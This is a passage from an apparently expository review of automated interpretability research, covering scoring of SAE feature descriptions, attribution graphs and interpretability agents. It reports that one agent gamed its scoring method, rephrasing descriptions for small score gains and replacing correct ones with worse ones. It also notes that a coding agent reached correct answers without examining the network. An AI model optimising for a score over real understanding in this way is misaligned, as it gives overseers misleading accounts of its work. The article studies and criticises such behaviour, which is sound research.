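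The clearest evidence against the scores comes from a feature that is active on the phrase "so far". Delphi's description was only "so far", and it scored 97.5% for detection. A human expert noticed that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", and wrote a description that covered all three phrases. The expert's description scored 59%, not much better than guessing.

Both descriptions predict that the feature is active on "We have sold forty tickets so far", but only the human description predicts this for "Thus far, nobody has replied". Every text that fits Delphi's description also fits the human one, so the extra detail can't have made the human description miss more active texts. It could only cause errors on inactive texts that contain "thus far" or "to date", and few random texts do. A careful reader would therefore have scored about equally well with either description.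 Most of the 38.5-point gap must come from the scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, misapplying the longer description.

The expert worked out that another feature anticipates a next token related to applications. That description scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are, like this one, about the output. Their agent could have investigated these features by steering, but rarely did because the results did not improve its score.

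### A bad scorer or muddled features?

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider two compatible explanations. One is that the scoring method penalises accuracy. More than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than the top examples and follow a much noisier pattern. An expert who accounts for them has to add qualifications, which make the description harder for the scoring model to use.

The other is that the features are muddled. An SAE can split one concept across several features, or combine unrelated concepts in one, so that no short description fits. The results support this too. The best description from any method scored 91.6% on average for features where a single token accounted for at least half of the total activation, and 76.7% for those where no token accounted for a tenth.

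But muddled features can't explain why the experts scored lower than Delphi, because the gap was no smaller on clean features. The experts were 19.5 points behind on the features dominated by one token and 16.7 points behind on the most diffuse ones. Muddled features probably limit how well any method can score, while the scoring model accounts for most of the experts' deficit. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on 27 features, with only five in each of those two groups. The judgement that the experts' descriptions were better also depends on criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne chose.

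A stronger scoring model might help. *C²R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, reports that GPT-5-mini matched human judgements 97.3% of the time as a scorer, and that its scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 with those from GPT-5. But a language model wrote the descriptions in that test, so the result may not carry over to the heavily qualified descriptions that experts write.

### Writing descriptions for the score

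These flaws get worse when a system optimises its descriptions for the score. In one run, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tested four theories about a feature over five rounds, then rephrased its description 45 times seeking a 2% improvement, without running another experiment. In other runs, it found a correct description partway through and replaced it with a worse one. Delphi and the agent both did worse than a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that everything they tried drifted towards gaming the scoring method.

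One response is to optimise for a measure that is harder to game. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a model write new texts from an explainer's description, tests whether they activate the feature in the target model, and trains the explainer on the results. For one feature, Neuronpedia's description referred broadly to web development instructions, and texts based on it did not activate the feature at all. The trained explainer identified the Dart programming language and its Flutter package, and texts based on its description activated the feature strongly. This test catches descriptions that are too broad, but one that is too narrow can still pass. In the earlier example, a description that mentioned only "so far" would pass because texts containing that phrase would activate the feature, even though the description omits "thus far" and "to date".

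### Scoring well without reading the description

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that some tests contain clues to their own answers. In the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, the program marks the strongly active tokens in active texts and a fixed number of tokens in inactive ones, but the way it calculates that number usually makes it too high. For GPT-2 small, the inactive texts had 3.6 marks on average and the active ones 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number used in inactive texts, averaged 96.9% accuracy across the two kinds of text, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the descriptions. A version of the rule that wasn't given the number in advance reached 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

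However, the language models themselves did not appear to follow the count, and removing the clue left the scores from one of them, a Llama model, about the same. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of features are wrong. On ordinary text without such clues, the scores do depend on the description. Simulated activity had an average correlation of 0.331 with real activity when the simulator got the right description, and 0.013 when it got another feature's. But an accuracy of 84% is hard to interpret if a rule that ignores the description can do better on the same test.

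### Descriptions of a network that has learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on the activity of Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on copies of those models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. Llama 3.1 70B described and scored 100 features from each SAE. In many settings the scores were similar, and for the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped.

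The scores fell almost to chance in a control where every token received a new random vector each time it appeared, so they were not meaningless. A random network, by contrast, still represents a given word consistently, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on the word "stop". The description "the word 'stop'" is then easy to write and correct, but its high score doesn't show that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. This spread increased in later layers of the trained model, which suggests more abstract features, while features of the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

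The result has limits, some of which Heap and colleagues point out. The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models, and an earlier study found that the scores separated the two well in one-layer models. Heap and colleagues claim only that an average score is not enough to show that SAEs find more in trained models. They recommend routinely testing a random version of the model as a baseline. Chen notes that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) got a similar result from SAEs with random feature directions.

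### Descriptions that fail causal tests

GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons had already failed a stricter test in 2023. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. In sentences written for the test, the neurons responded to only 64% of the words that fit their descriptions. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". The descriptions also covered only 50% of the words that activated the neurons in a large corpus.

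The original test missed such errors because it used only ten texts per neuron, five that strongly activated it and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can only show up if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all texts do, the probability is

$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

which is about 0.5% if one text in a thousand mentions that year. Otherwise the wrong description can get a perfect score.

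The researchers also tested whether the neurons did what their descriptions implied. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so influential neurons did exist, but the descriptions didn't help to find them.

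However, the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the answer, and even the influential groups contained hundreds of neurons. SAE features are easier to describe than individual neurons and may also do better on causal tests, so this result shouldn't count directly against them.

### Better tests

The simplest fix is to report more. Van der Ben and colleagues want to keep automatic scoring, which they consider the most scalable approach available. They propose a checklist that covers the corpus, how the texts were chosen, the number of draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. They suggest redrawing the sample several times, and treating the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict. Chen would add the score of the best rule that ignores the description.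 These additions are easy to report, but they can only expose a weak test, not strengthen it.

Harder inactive texts help distinguish a precise description from one that is too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses texts that activate a similar feature but not the one being tested. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests each description on 20 active texts covering four levels of strength, ten inactive texts and ten near misses. Suppose the near misses for the earlier feature that responds to "stop" after a negation all contain "stop" without a negation before it. The description "the word 'stop'" would then be right about 30 of the 40 texts, or 75%, while "'stop' after a negation" would be right about all 40.

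Researchers can also test the scores themselves. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checks whether a score can detect a description that is too general, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs, or too specific, such as "black cat" for one that responds to all cats. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses 80 artificial features with known correct descriptions. It pairs each correct description with a false one that identifies the same active texts but reverses which of them activate the feature more strongly. A test that only checks whether a feature is active cannot distinguish the two descriptions.

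None of this shows how a feature affects the output. Delphi, by Paulo and colleagues, therefore includes an intervention score, which rates a description by the effects of changing the feature. They found that this score could explain features that the other scores missed. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that covers both what activates a feature and what the feature causes. Two researchers, who could not see the agent's scores or each other's ratings, judged its interpretations of 40 features, and the paper reports that their judgements agreed with the scores.

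Causal tests need careful controls of their own. If a researcher replaces the model's activity with an edited SAE reconstruction, the output may change simply because the reconstruction is incomplete. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the missing part, which for a single feature means changing the original activity $x$ to

$$x' = x + (f'_i - f_i)\,d_i$$

where $f_i$ and $f'_i$ are the feature's old and new amounts and $d_i$ is its direction. Even then, the edit can change the answer through a route that the model does not normally use. The opposite error is also possible, because a backup can hide the effect of removing a feature, as it did for the name movers.

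## Can AI explain how the parts of a circuit work together?

Explaining how a model gets from a question to its answer takes more than a good description of each part of the circuit. Someone also has to work out what each part passes on to the others, as Wang and colleagues did by hand for the IOI circuit. Since 2025, researchers have often started this work from an attribution graph, and most attempts to automate it focus on reading the graph, which is slow to do by hand.

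### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps which features influenced each other and the output for one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The main obstacle to tracing influence between features is the MLP layers. An SAE can find features before and after an MLP layer, but the layer itself is nonlinear, so there is no simple way to divide its output among the features that went in. Ameisen and colleagues replace it with a transcoder. This is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using only a few active features at a time. In their "cross-layer" version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer $\ell$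 is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ is the activity of the features at layer $\ell'$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions in which they write.

Replacing all the MLPs with transcoder features gives a "replacement model". The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add back the transcoder's errors and fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The outputs then match exactly, although the replacement may still reach them by a different mechanism.

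With those values fixed, each feature's effect on the next is linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives input from a "Dallas" feature with activity 5 and connection strength 0.6, and from a "state" feature with activity 2 and strength 0.5. The edges are 3 and 1, so "Dallas" supplies three quarters of the input. (These numbers are invented.)

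A full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain. The graph also can't show why a head attended to one token and not another, because the method takes the attention weights as given.

### Reading a graph by hand

The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin". *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who read the graphs by hand found much the same two steps in several models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model first recalls that Dallas is in Texas, which the prompt never mentions, and then recalls the capital of Texas.

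To see those steps among hundreds of features, researchers group features with similar roles into "supernodes". Which features count as similar depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked the 18-layer model to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and found three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the three features belong together, but they might not in a prompt about digital cameras. The researchers tried clustering features automatically, by the directions they write in or by their connections, but no automated method covered all the groupings they needed. They also found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones.

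They then test the finished diagram by changing one supernode and checking whether the others respond as the edges predict. On "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to estimate the sum along one path and work out its last digit along another. When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. The diagram was therefore right about the separate paths but did not fully predict the result.

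Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues released *Circuit-Tracer*, an open-source library that generates these graphs, so producing one is now routine. But reading one takes an experienced researcher about two hours per prompt, according to an estimate cited by Birardi and Paulo (2025) in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*.

### Grouping features with probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo address this by testing how each feature responds to a few related prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five "probe prompts" about them, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". A program records every feature's activity on these prompts, then uses fixed rules to assign each feature a role.

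The program labels one feature in the Dallas graph "Say (capital)", meaning that it promotes "capital" as the next word. The label is based on a probe that contains "the capital city", where the feature's activity reaches 63 on the word "the", just before "capital". The original prompt alone would suggest a detector for "is", because the feature is active on that word, though with a strength of only 3.6. Other rules pick out features that respond to one particular word, a family of related words, or a relationship such as "containing". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

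Fixed rules let a researcher trace every assignment to the threshold responsible. However, Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on a few pilot circuits and have not measured how much the thresholds affect the results.

For the Dallas prompt, the program grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, while a version made by hand grouped 21 features into five. The automatic supernodes carried 53% of the influence from input to output, compared with 30% for the manual ones. This is unsurprising, since they contained over 20 times as many features.

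A swap experiment tests the groups more directly. The researchers gave the model a question about a city in another state, suppressed the features for that state, and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. If the labels are right, the model should then answer "Austin". It did so for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic supernodes, for 38 with the manual ones, and for none with random features from the same layers. The close scores are only a partial comparison of the manual and automatic methods, because only the Dallas graph had manual labels, so the features to suppress came from the automatic method in both cases.

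Across all 2,450 pairs of states, the automatic supernodes redirected the answer 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features. Birardi and Paulo counted a success if any combination of city, state and capital features worked, and searched for the best strength for each pair, but they did the same for the random features. The method did about as well on questions about who wrote the book in which a character appears (77.8%), worse on who founded the company that makes a product (41.7%), and badly on the first names of painters (18.9%). All the tests used two-step facts and Gemma-2-2B.

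In three of these four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but didn't steer the model towards any particular answer. So if changing a supernode makes the right answer disappear, that alone doesn't confirm the supernode's label. Getting the model to give a specific different answer is much stronger evidence.

### Grouping neurons by causes and effects

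ADAG (Arora and colleagues, April 2026) groups the nodes of a graph by what causes their activity and how they affect the output. It uses the target model's own MLP neurons, so it doesn't need a trained transcoder. Earlier, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of SAE features, and that around 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement.

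For each neuron, ADAG computes an "attribution profile" with two parts. If $m$ is the neuron's activity, $x_i$ the vector for input token $i$ and $y_j$ the logit of possible output $j$, the parts are

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{output}_j = m\, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

The first estimates how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activity, and the second estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate answer. Ordinary autointerpretability mainly considers the token where a neuron is active and what the neuron promotes at that position. Arora and colleagues found that this misses a lot. After the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were increasingly insufficient to explain why a neuron was active.

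Two neurons belong together if both parts of their profiles match. ADAG measures the similarity of the inputs, $p$, and of the outputs, $q$, sets any negative value to zero, and combines them with a harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with $p = 0.9$. If they have similar effects on the answer, with $q = 0.6$, then $s = 0.72$. If one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, $q$ might be −0.3. An ordinary average of $p$ and $q$ would still be 0.3, but $s$ is zero, so the score doesn't favour grouping them. A group of neurons with opposite effects is useless for steering. With 16 groups, 14.4% of the pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects on the output when a standard clustering algorithm (k-means) chose the groups, compared with 0.1% for ADAG. A person still chooses the number of groups.

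Language models then write one description of each group's inputs and another of its outputs, and other models score the descriptions by simulation. On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas circuit, an expert's descriptions of the inputs scored 0.78 on average, and the best of a model's 20 descriptions scored 0.77. For outputs, the expert scored 0.65 and the model 0.81. The model may have scored higher on outputs partly because it had 20 attempts and because descriptions written by models suit the scoring model better, a problem that had already affected human experts in tests on single features.

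The steering results are more convincing. ADAG sorted the neurons for a set of questions about capitals into 64 groups, and the researchers switched off one group at a time. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

| Group switched off | Result |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
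| "not[southern capitals]" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

In the first case, the model seems to find the state but fail to take the second step, as the two-step account predicts. Nobody had to group or label the neurons by hand to find this. But switching off most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers, so these experiments don't confirm those groups' labels.

### Giving the descriptions to a language model

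The simplest approach ignores the connections. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. They then gave GPT-5 mini the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the target model's three most likely answers, and asked it to form supernodes. It assigned the remaining features in batches of 50, then merged or removed supernodes where necessary.

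The researchers tested this on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. GPT-5 mini made a supernode for the unstated state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the features were present but GPT-5 mini missed them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the supernodes generally made the right answer less probable, and amplifying them made it more probable.

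That is a very good result, but the task is easy partly because the researchers knew that the intermediate step was probably there, and GPT-5 mini was given the question and can surely identify where Dallas is. Only one graph lacked the intermediate step, so the test can't show how often GPT-5 mini would invent a plausible step that the target model did not take. Instructions to take names only from the feature descriptions should reduce this risk. Prompts on which the target model is known to use a shortcut would be worth trying.

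Patel and colleagues also compared their supernodes with manual ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a model received a description of a supernode and had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to a feature in it. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate features in the supernode.

| How the features were grouped | Correct feature picked | Correct texts picked |
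|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| By GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| By GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |

GPT-5 mini's large lead in the first test is probably misleading. It formed its supernodes by sorting feature descriptions, and in the test a model has to match feature descriptions to supernodes. People may group features that do the same job in the prompt even if their descriptions look unrelated, like the three "digital" features in the acronym. In the second test, which uses the texts themselves, GPT-5 mini's supernodes and people's score about the same.

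The low price is the main attraction. A heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents to annotate, and one with around 585 features costs about 60 cents. Patel and colleagues estimate that the same work takes one to two hours per graph by hand. They could therefore annotate graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia without knowing in advance what they were looking for. At 5 cents each, this would cost about $50, compared with at least 1,000 hours of manual work. GPT-5.4 rated the results for signs of unexpected or multi-step computation. The researchers then reviewed the ten most promising and found two interesting.

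In one case, Gemma-2-2B completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were already active, although the text had not mentioned water, and the model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that it was planning ahead. But it may just associate "North Fork" with rivers, and they report no steering experiment that would distinguish the two explanations.

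On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known mechanism. People reading a graph use each feature's layer, its position, and its influence on other features, but GPT-5 mini is given none of this information. A capital city question can be understood from the names of the concepts involved, but addition depends on how rough sizes and final digits are combined.

### Asking questions about a graph

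Researchers often want the answer to a specific question about a computation rather than a diagram of the whole thing. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) built a multi-agent system that answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features, by following the edges of the graph over several steps. They adapt the system to each new kind of task by supplying written instructions and suitable tools, without further training.

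In one test, Circuit Oracle had to detect spurious features in the circuits behind probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. A probe that appears to recognise a person's profession, for instance, might really rely on signs of gender. In another test, the system had to extract hidden knowledge from models fine-tuned on a version of the game Taboo, in which the model must not reveal a secret word. On both tests, it did about as well as or better than specialised methods that don't use the graph. Its main benefit is therefore that one system can handle different questions. If a specialised method does equally well without the graph, the result isn't evidence that reading the graph was necessary.

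### HyVE: observe, hypothesise, validate

The systems that group features start with a graph and mostly run experiments at the end, to check the result. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), which uses experiments to arrive at the explanation. A person gives HyVE an already localised circuit of whole attention heads and MLP layers, along with a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs. HyVE then studies one component at a time.

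Take a small transformer that reads letters and outputs the fraction so far that are "x". For "c x a" the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. HyVE might investigate the MLP in the first layer as follows:

1. Observe. The language model plans a measurement, writes the code and runs it. It finds that the size of the MLP's output differs between "x" and other letters.
2. Hypothesise. It proposes that the MLP detects whether the current letter is "x".
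3. Validate. It plans an intervention that could prove this wrong, such as copying the MLP's activity from an "x" to another letter and vice versa. If the hypothesis is right, giving "c" the activity of "x" should make the model treat the text as "x x a" and output 1, 1, 2/3.
4. Decide. If the result supports the hypothesis, HyVE moves on to the next component. If not, it adds the failed hypothesis to its notes and proposes another, up to three in total.

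After HyVE has finished with all the components, it gives each one a role tag from a list of five. In the example, the MLP is an "indicator" and the attention head that calculates the fraction is an "aggregator". HyVE doesn't see the list until this point, so that it won't force its hypotheses to fit the tags. It also writes a short description of each component and infers the task the whole circuit performs.

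To score the results, Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench from 84 of the artificial models in InterpBench, whose circuits are known by design. They traced each of the 163 components back to the line of the program it implements. They left out the two IOI models, because an agent might remember the published answer. The table shows how HyVE did with four different language models:

| Language model | Correct role tags | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error | Soundness of validation plans (0 to 2) |
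|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The description scores are the most informative, and they are mediocre. Role tags are less informative because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers", so an agent that always gave that answer would be right 44% of the time. Two language models judged the descriptions and the lower score counted, so 0.59 is a conservative figure. On a sample, the models' scores agreed well with human judges' scores.

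The benchmark also provides little evidence about whether AI can explain how components work together. The average circuit has only about two components, and HyVE's account of how information flows between them does not count towards any score.

### Where HyVE fails

Khan and colleagues conclude that HyVE fails more often when it tests hypotheses than when it forms them. For a sample of 17 components, people rated whether each first hypothesis followed from the observations. The hypotheses from GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged 1.94 out of 2, while the models' plans for testing them scored between 1.24 and 1.71.

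Bad plans often rely on a test that could succeed even if the hypothesis were false. For example, an agent studying a model that detects spam keywords hypothesized that an MLP collects information from earlier words. It planned to disrupt the MLP and see whether performance dropped. But performance would also drop if the MLP used only the current word, which is what it actually does. The test would show that the MLP matters, which the agent already knew because the MLP was in the circuit.

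Coding errors can also stop a good plan from producing results. GPT-5.4 had the soundest plans, but nearly half of its code failed, so it left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did. Many of the errors were simple, such as arrays of the wrong shape, or positions that were off by one because the agent didn't count the start-of-text token. Better tools should fix many of these errors, but they won't fix uninformative experiments.

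The researchers' conclusion needs qualifying because a hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be wrong. Without the validation stage, HyVE kept its first hypothesis, and its description score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 with Gemini and from 0.46 to 0.45 with GPT. Many first hypotheses were therefore wrong or incomplete, and validation corrected few of them. Validation helped more with inferring the task, where Gemini's score fell from 83% to 69% without it.

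An agent can also infer the task without studying the network. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, the same information as HyVE but no prescribed steps. On 31 circuits, using the same underlying language model, it identified the task as often as HyVE did (76.7%). But it ran a causal intervention on only 15 of them. On another 12 it relied on observation alone, and on the remaining four it worked out the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. A correct description of the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the mechanism, and this caveat also applies to Gemini's 83%.

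### An arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that helps Llama-3-8B, a normally trained model, add three numbers. Some of the circuit's attention heads carry the numbers to the last position. Removing others makes little difference, although they look important because their output points towards the right answer. The researchers ran their own interventions to establish what each component does, and three people then judged HyVE's descriptions.

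| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's result is impressive for a real model, and it probably didn't come from memory, because the paper on this circuit appeared after the models' reported training cutoff. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, did worst here. It often inferred that a component caused the answer because the component's activity correlated with it. This is only one circuit, but it suggests that success on small artificial models poorly predicts which agent will handle redundant and misleading components in a real one.

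## Can AI agents plan and run an interpretability investigation?

A pipeline such as Delphi gives a language model a fixed set of texts and prompts it for a description. An interpretability agent chooses the next inputs itself and can revise its hypothesis when the results contradict it. HyVE works this way on one component at a time, but a person first supplies the circuit, and its stages run in a fixed order. Other agents have more freedom. Some must find the relevant feature among more than a hundred thousand, and some start with only a suspicion that something is wrong with the model.

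### MAIA, an early agent for image neurons

Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent) in 2024 to study neurons in vision models. *AnyBottle* (2026), which reuses MAIA to label visual concepts, lists MAIA's tools. One returns the real images that activate a neuron most. Others generate images from written prompts, edit existing images, or run images through the target model and report the neuron's activity. The agent writes Python code that combines these tools, uses the results to update its hypothesis, and repeats until it is confident. In *AnyBottle*, it must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

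MAIA differs from MILAN in that it can make new images, while MILAN could only describe the images that happened to activate a neuron. If the images that most activate a neuron all show dogs on grass, a researcher can't tell from them whether the neuron responds to dogs, to grass or only to the two together. An agent with MAIA's tools can generate a dog on a sofa and an empty lawn, or edit the dog out of one of the original pictures, and measure the neuron's activity each time. Wang and colleagues did something similar by hand when they wrote swapped-name sentences to separate two explanations of the S-inhibition heads.

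The original MAIA ran on a GPT-4 vision model and had to put all the code for an experiment into a single function. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, SAIA, that can write several blocks of code per experiment and reuse variables from earlier experiments.

### InterpAgent: finding features and explaining them

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. Its system, InterpAgent, has one part that finds features and another that explains them, because a good description is of little use to someone who doesn't know which of many thousands of features to look at.

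The first part, FeatureFinder, starts from a request such as "find features related to Spanish":

1. It assembles groups of prompts, for example in Spanish and in other languages.
2. It records the activity of every feature on every prompt, and clusters the prompts by their activity.
3. For each feature, it runs a statistical test of whether activity is higher in one group than in the rest, with a correction for the large number of tests.
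4. It discards features for which the difference is small, and a language model screens the others.

The screening is severe. For the Romance languages, FeatureFinder returned 2,453 candidates and the language model kept 18.

The most informative test used a transformer trained on Python code with most of its weights forced to zero, which makes its neurons easier to interpret. Researchers had already analysed some of its circuits by hand and found four first-layer neurons that help the model close a quotation with the right kind of mark. FeatureFinder recovered two of the four. It took under two minutes, compared with about a day for a researcher. One of the two it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks, so comparing the two kinds could not reveal it, a limitation that activation patching shares.

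The second part, FeatureExplainer, tries to improve a description through repeated tests. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them through the target model. Seven measures score the description, including versions of detection and fuzzing. The agent looks at the weakest scores, writes a revised description and tests that too. At the end it ranks all the descriptions on each measure and averages the ranks:

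$$\bar{r}(h) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{m=1}^{7} r_m(h)$$

where $r_m(h)$ is the position of description $h$ on measure $m$, and the lowest average wins. If two descriptions with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

For one feature, the one-pass description mentioned expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology. It had missed that the texts were in informal French, which all four revisions included. Across many features, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often the original description came first and how often one of up to four revisions did:

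| Language model | Original came first | A revision came first | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

These numbers don't support their conclusion that refinement consistently beats one-pass descriptions. With one original and four revisions, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance if all five were equally good. Gemini's result is almost exactly that, Claude's is slightly higher but covers only 60 features, and GPT-4o mini's is lower. The 80% is a rough benchmark because the revisions often resemble each other, so they aren't four independent chances to beat the original. Later revisions were not clearly better either. In one layer, Gemini's fourth revision came first for 13% of features and the original for 21%.

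The ranking is also noisy. Two of the revised descriptions of the French feature have nearly the same meaning, that it detects informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. In the test of one description, the feature was 2.53 standard deviations more active on the texts that should activate it than on the controls, but in the test of the other it was 0.72 standard deviations less active. Near-synonymous descriptions can get opposite results because the agent writes new test texts for each one.

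InterpAgent is cheap, at 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o mini, though that is about 34 times the cost of a single pass. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that it would cost 12 cents with GPT-5.4. But Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent also failed to outscore Delphi, so there is little evidence yet that running experiments leads to better-scoring descriptions.

### Finding one feature among 131,072

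*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual task: the agent gets a concept and has to find the feature that best represents it in a dictionary of 131,072 SAE features for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, three of which occur at two layers. The concepts include cats, several languages, tax filing and weather forecasts.

The agent writes up to 64 texts per request. It can ask which features are most active on them, or measure how active specific features are. It decides how many requests to make, then submits a single feature. The evaluator tests this feature on 20 texts the agent has not seen: eight that express the concept, eight that are easy to confuse with it, and four on unrelated subjects. When the concept is Portuguese, one of the easily confused texts is an English sentence about Portuguese grammar.

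Three scores measure different qualities of the feature. The first is how prominent the feature is when the concept is present:

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $r_f$ is the feature's average position when all features are ordered by their activity on the eight positive texts, and $r_{\text{exp}}$ is the position of a reference feature that experts chose. A score of 100 means the feature is as prominent as the reference feature, and more prominent features score higher.

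The second is selectivity:

$$\text{Activation} = 100 \times \max(0,\; 2\,\mathrm{AUROC} - 1)$$

The AUROC is the probability that a random positive text activates the feature more than a random control text does, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100.

The third is steering. The evaluator adds the feature's direction to Gemma's activity while it answers 20 ordinary requests, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer expresses the concept:

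$$\text{Steering} = 25 \times \max(0,\; T_f - T_c)$$

where $T_f$ is the average rating with the feature, and $T_c$ is the average rating either without steering or with a random direction of the same size, whichever is higher.

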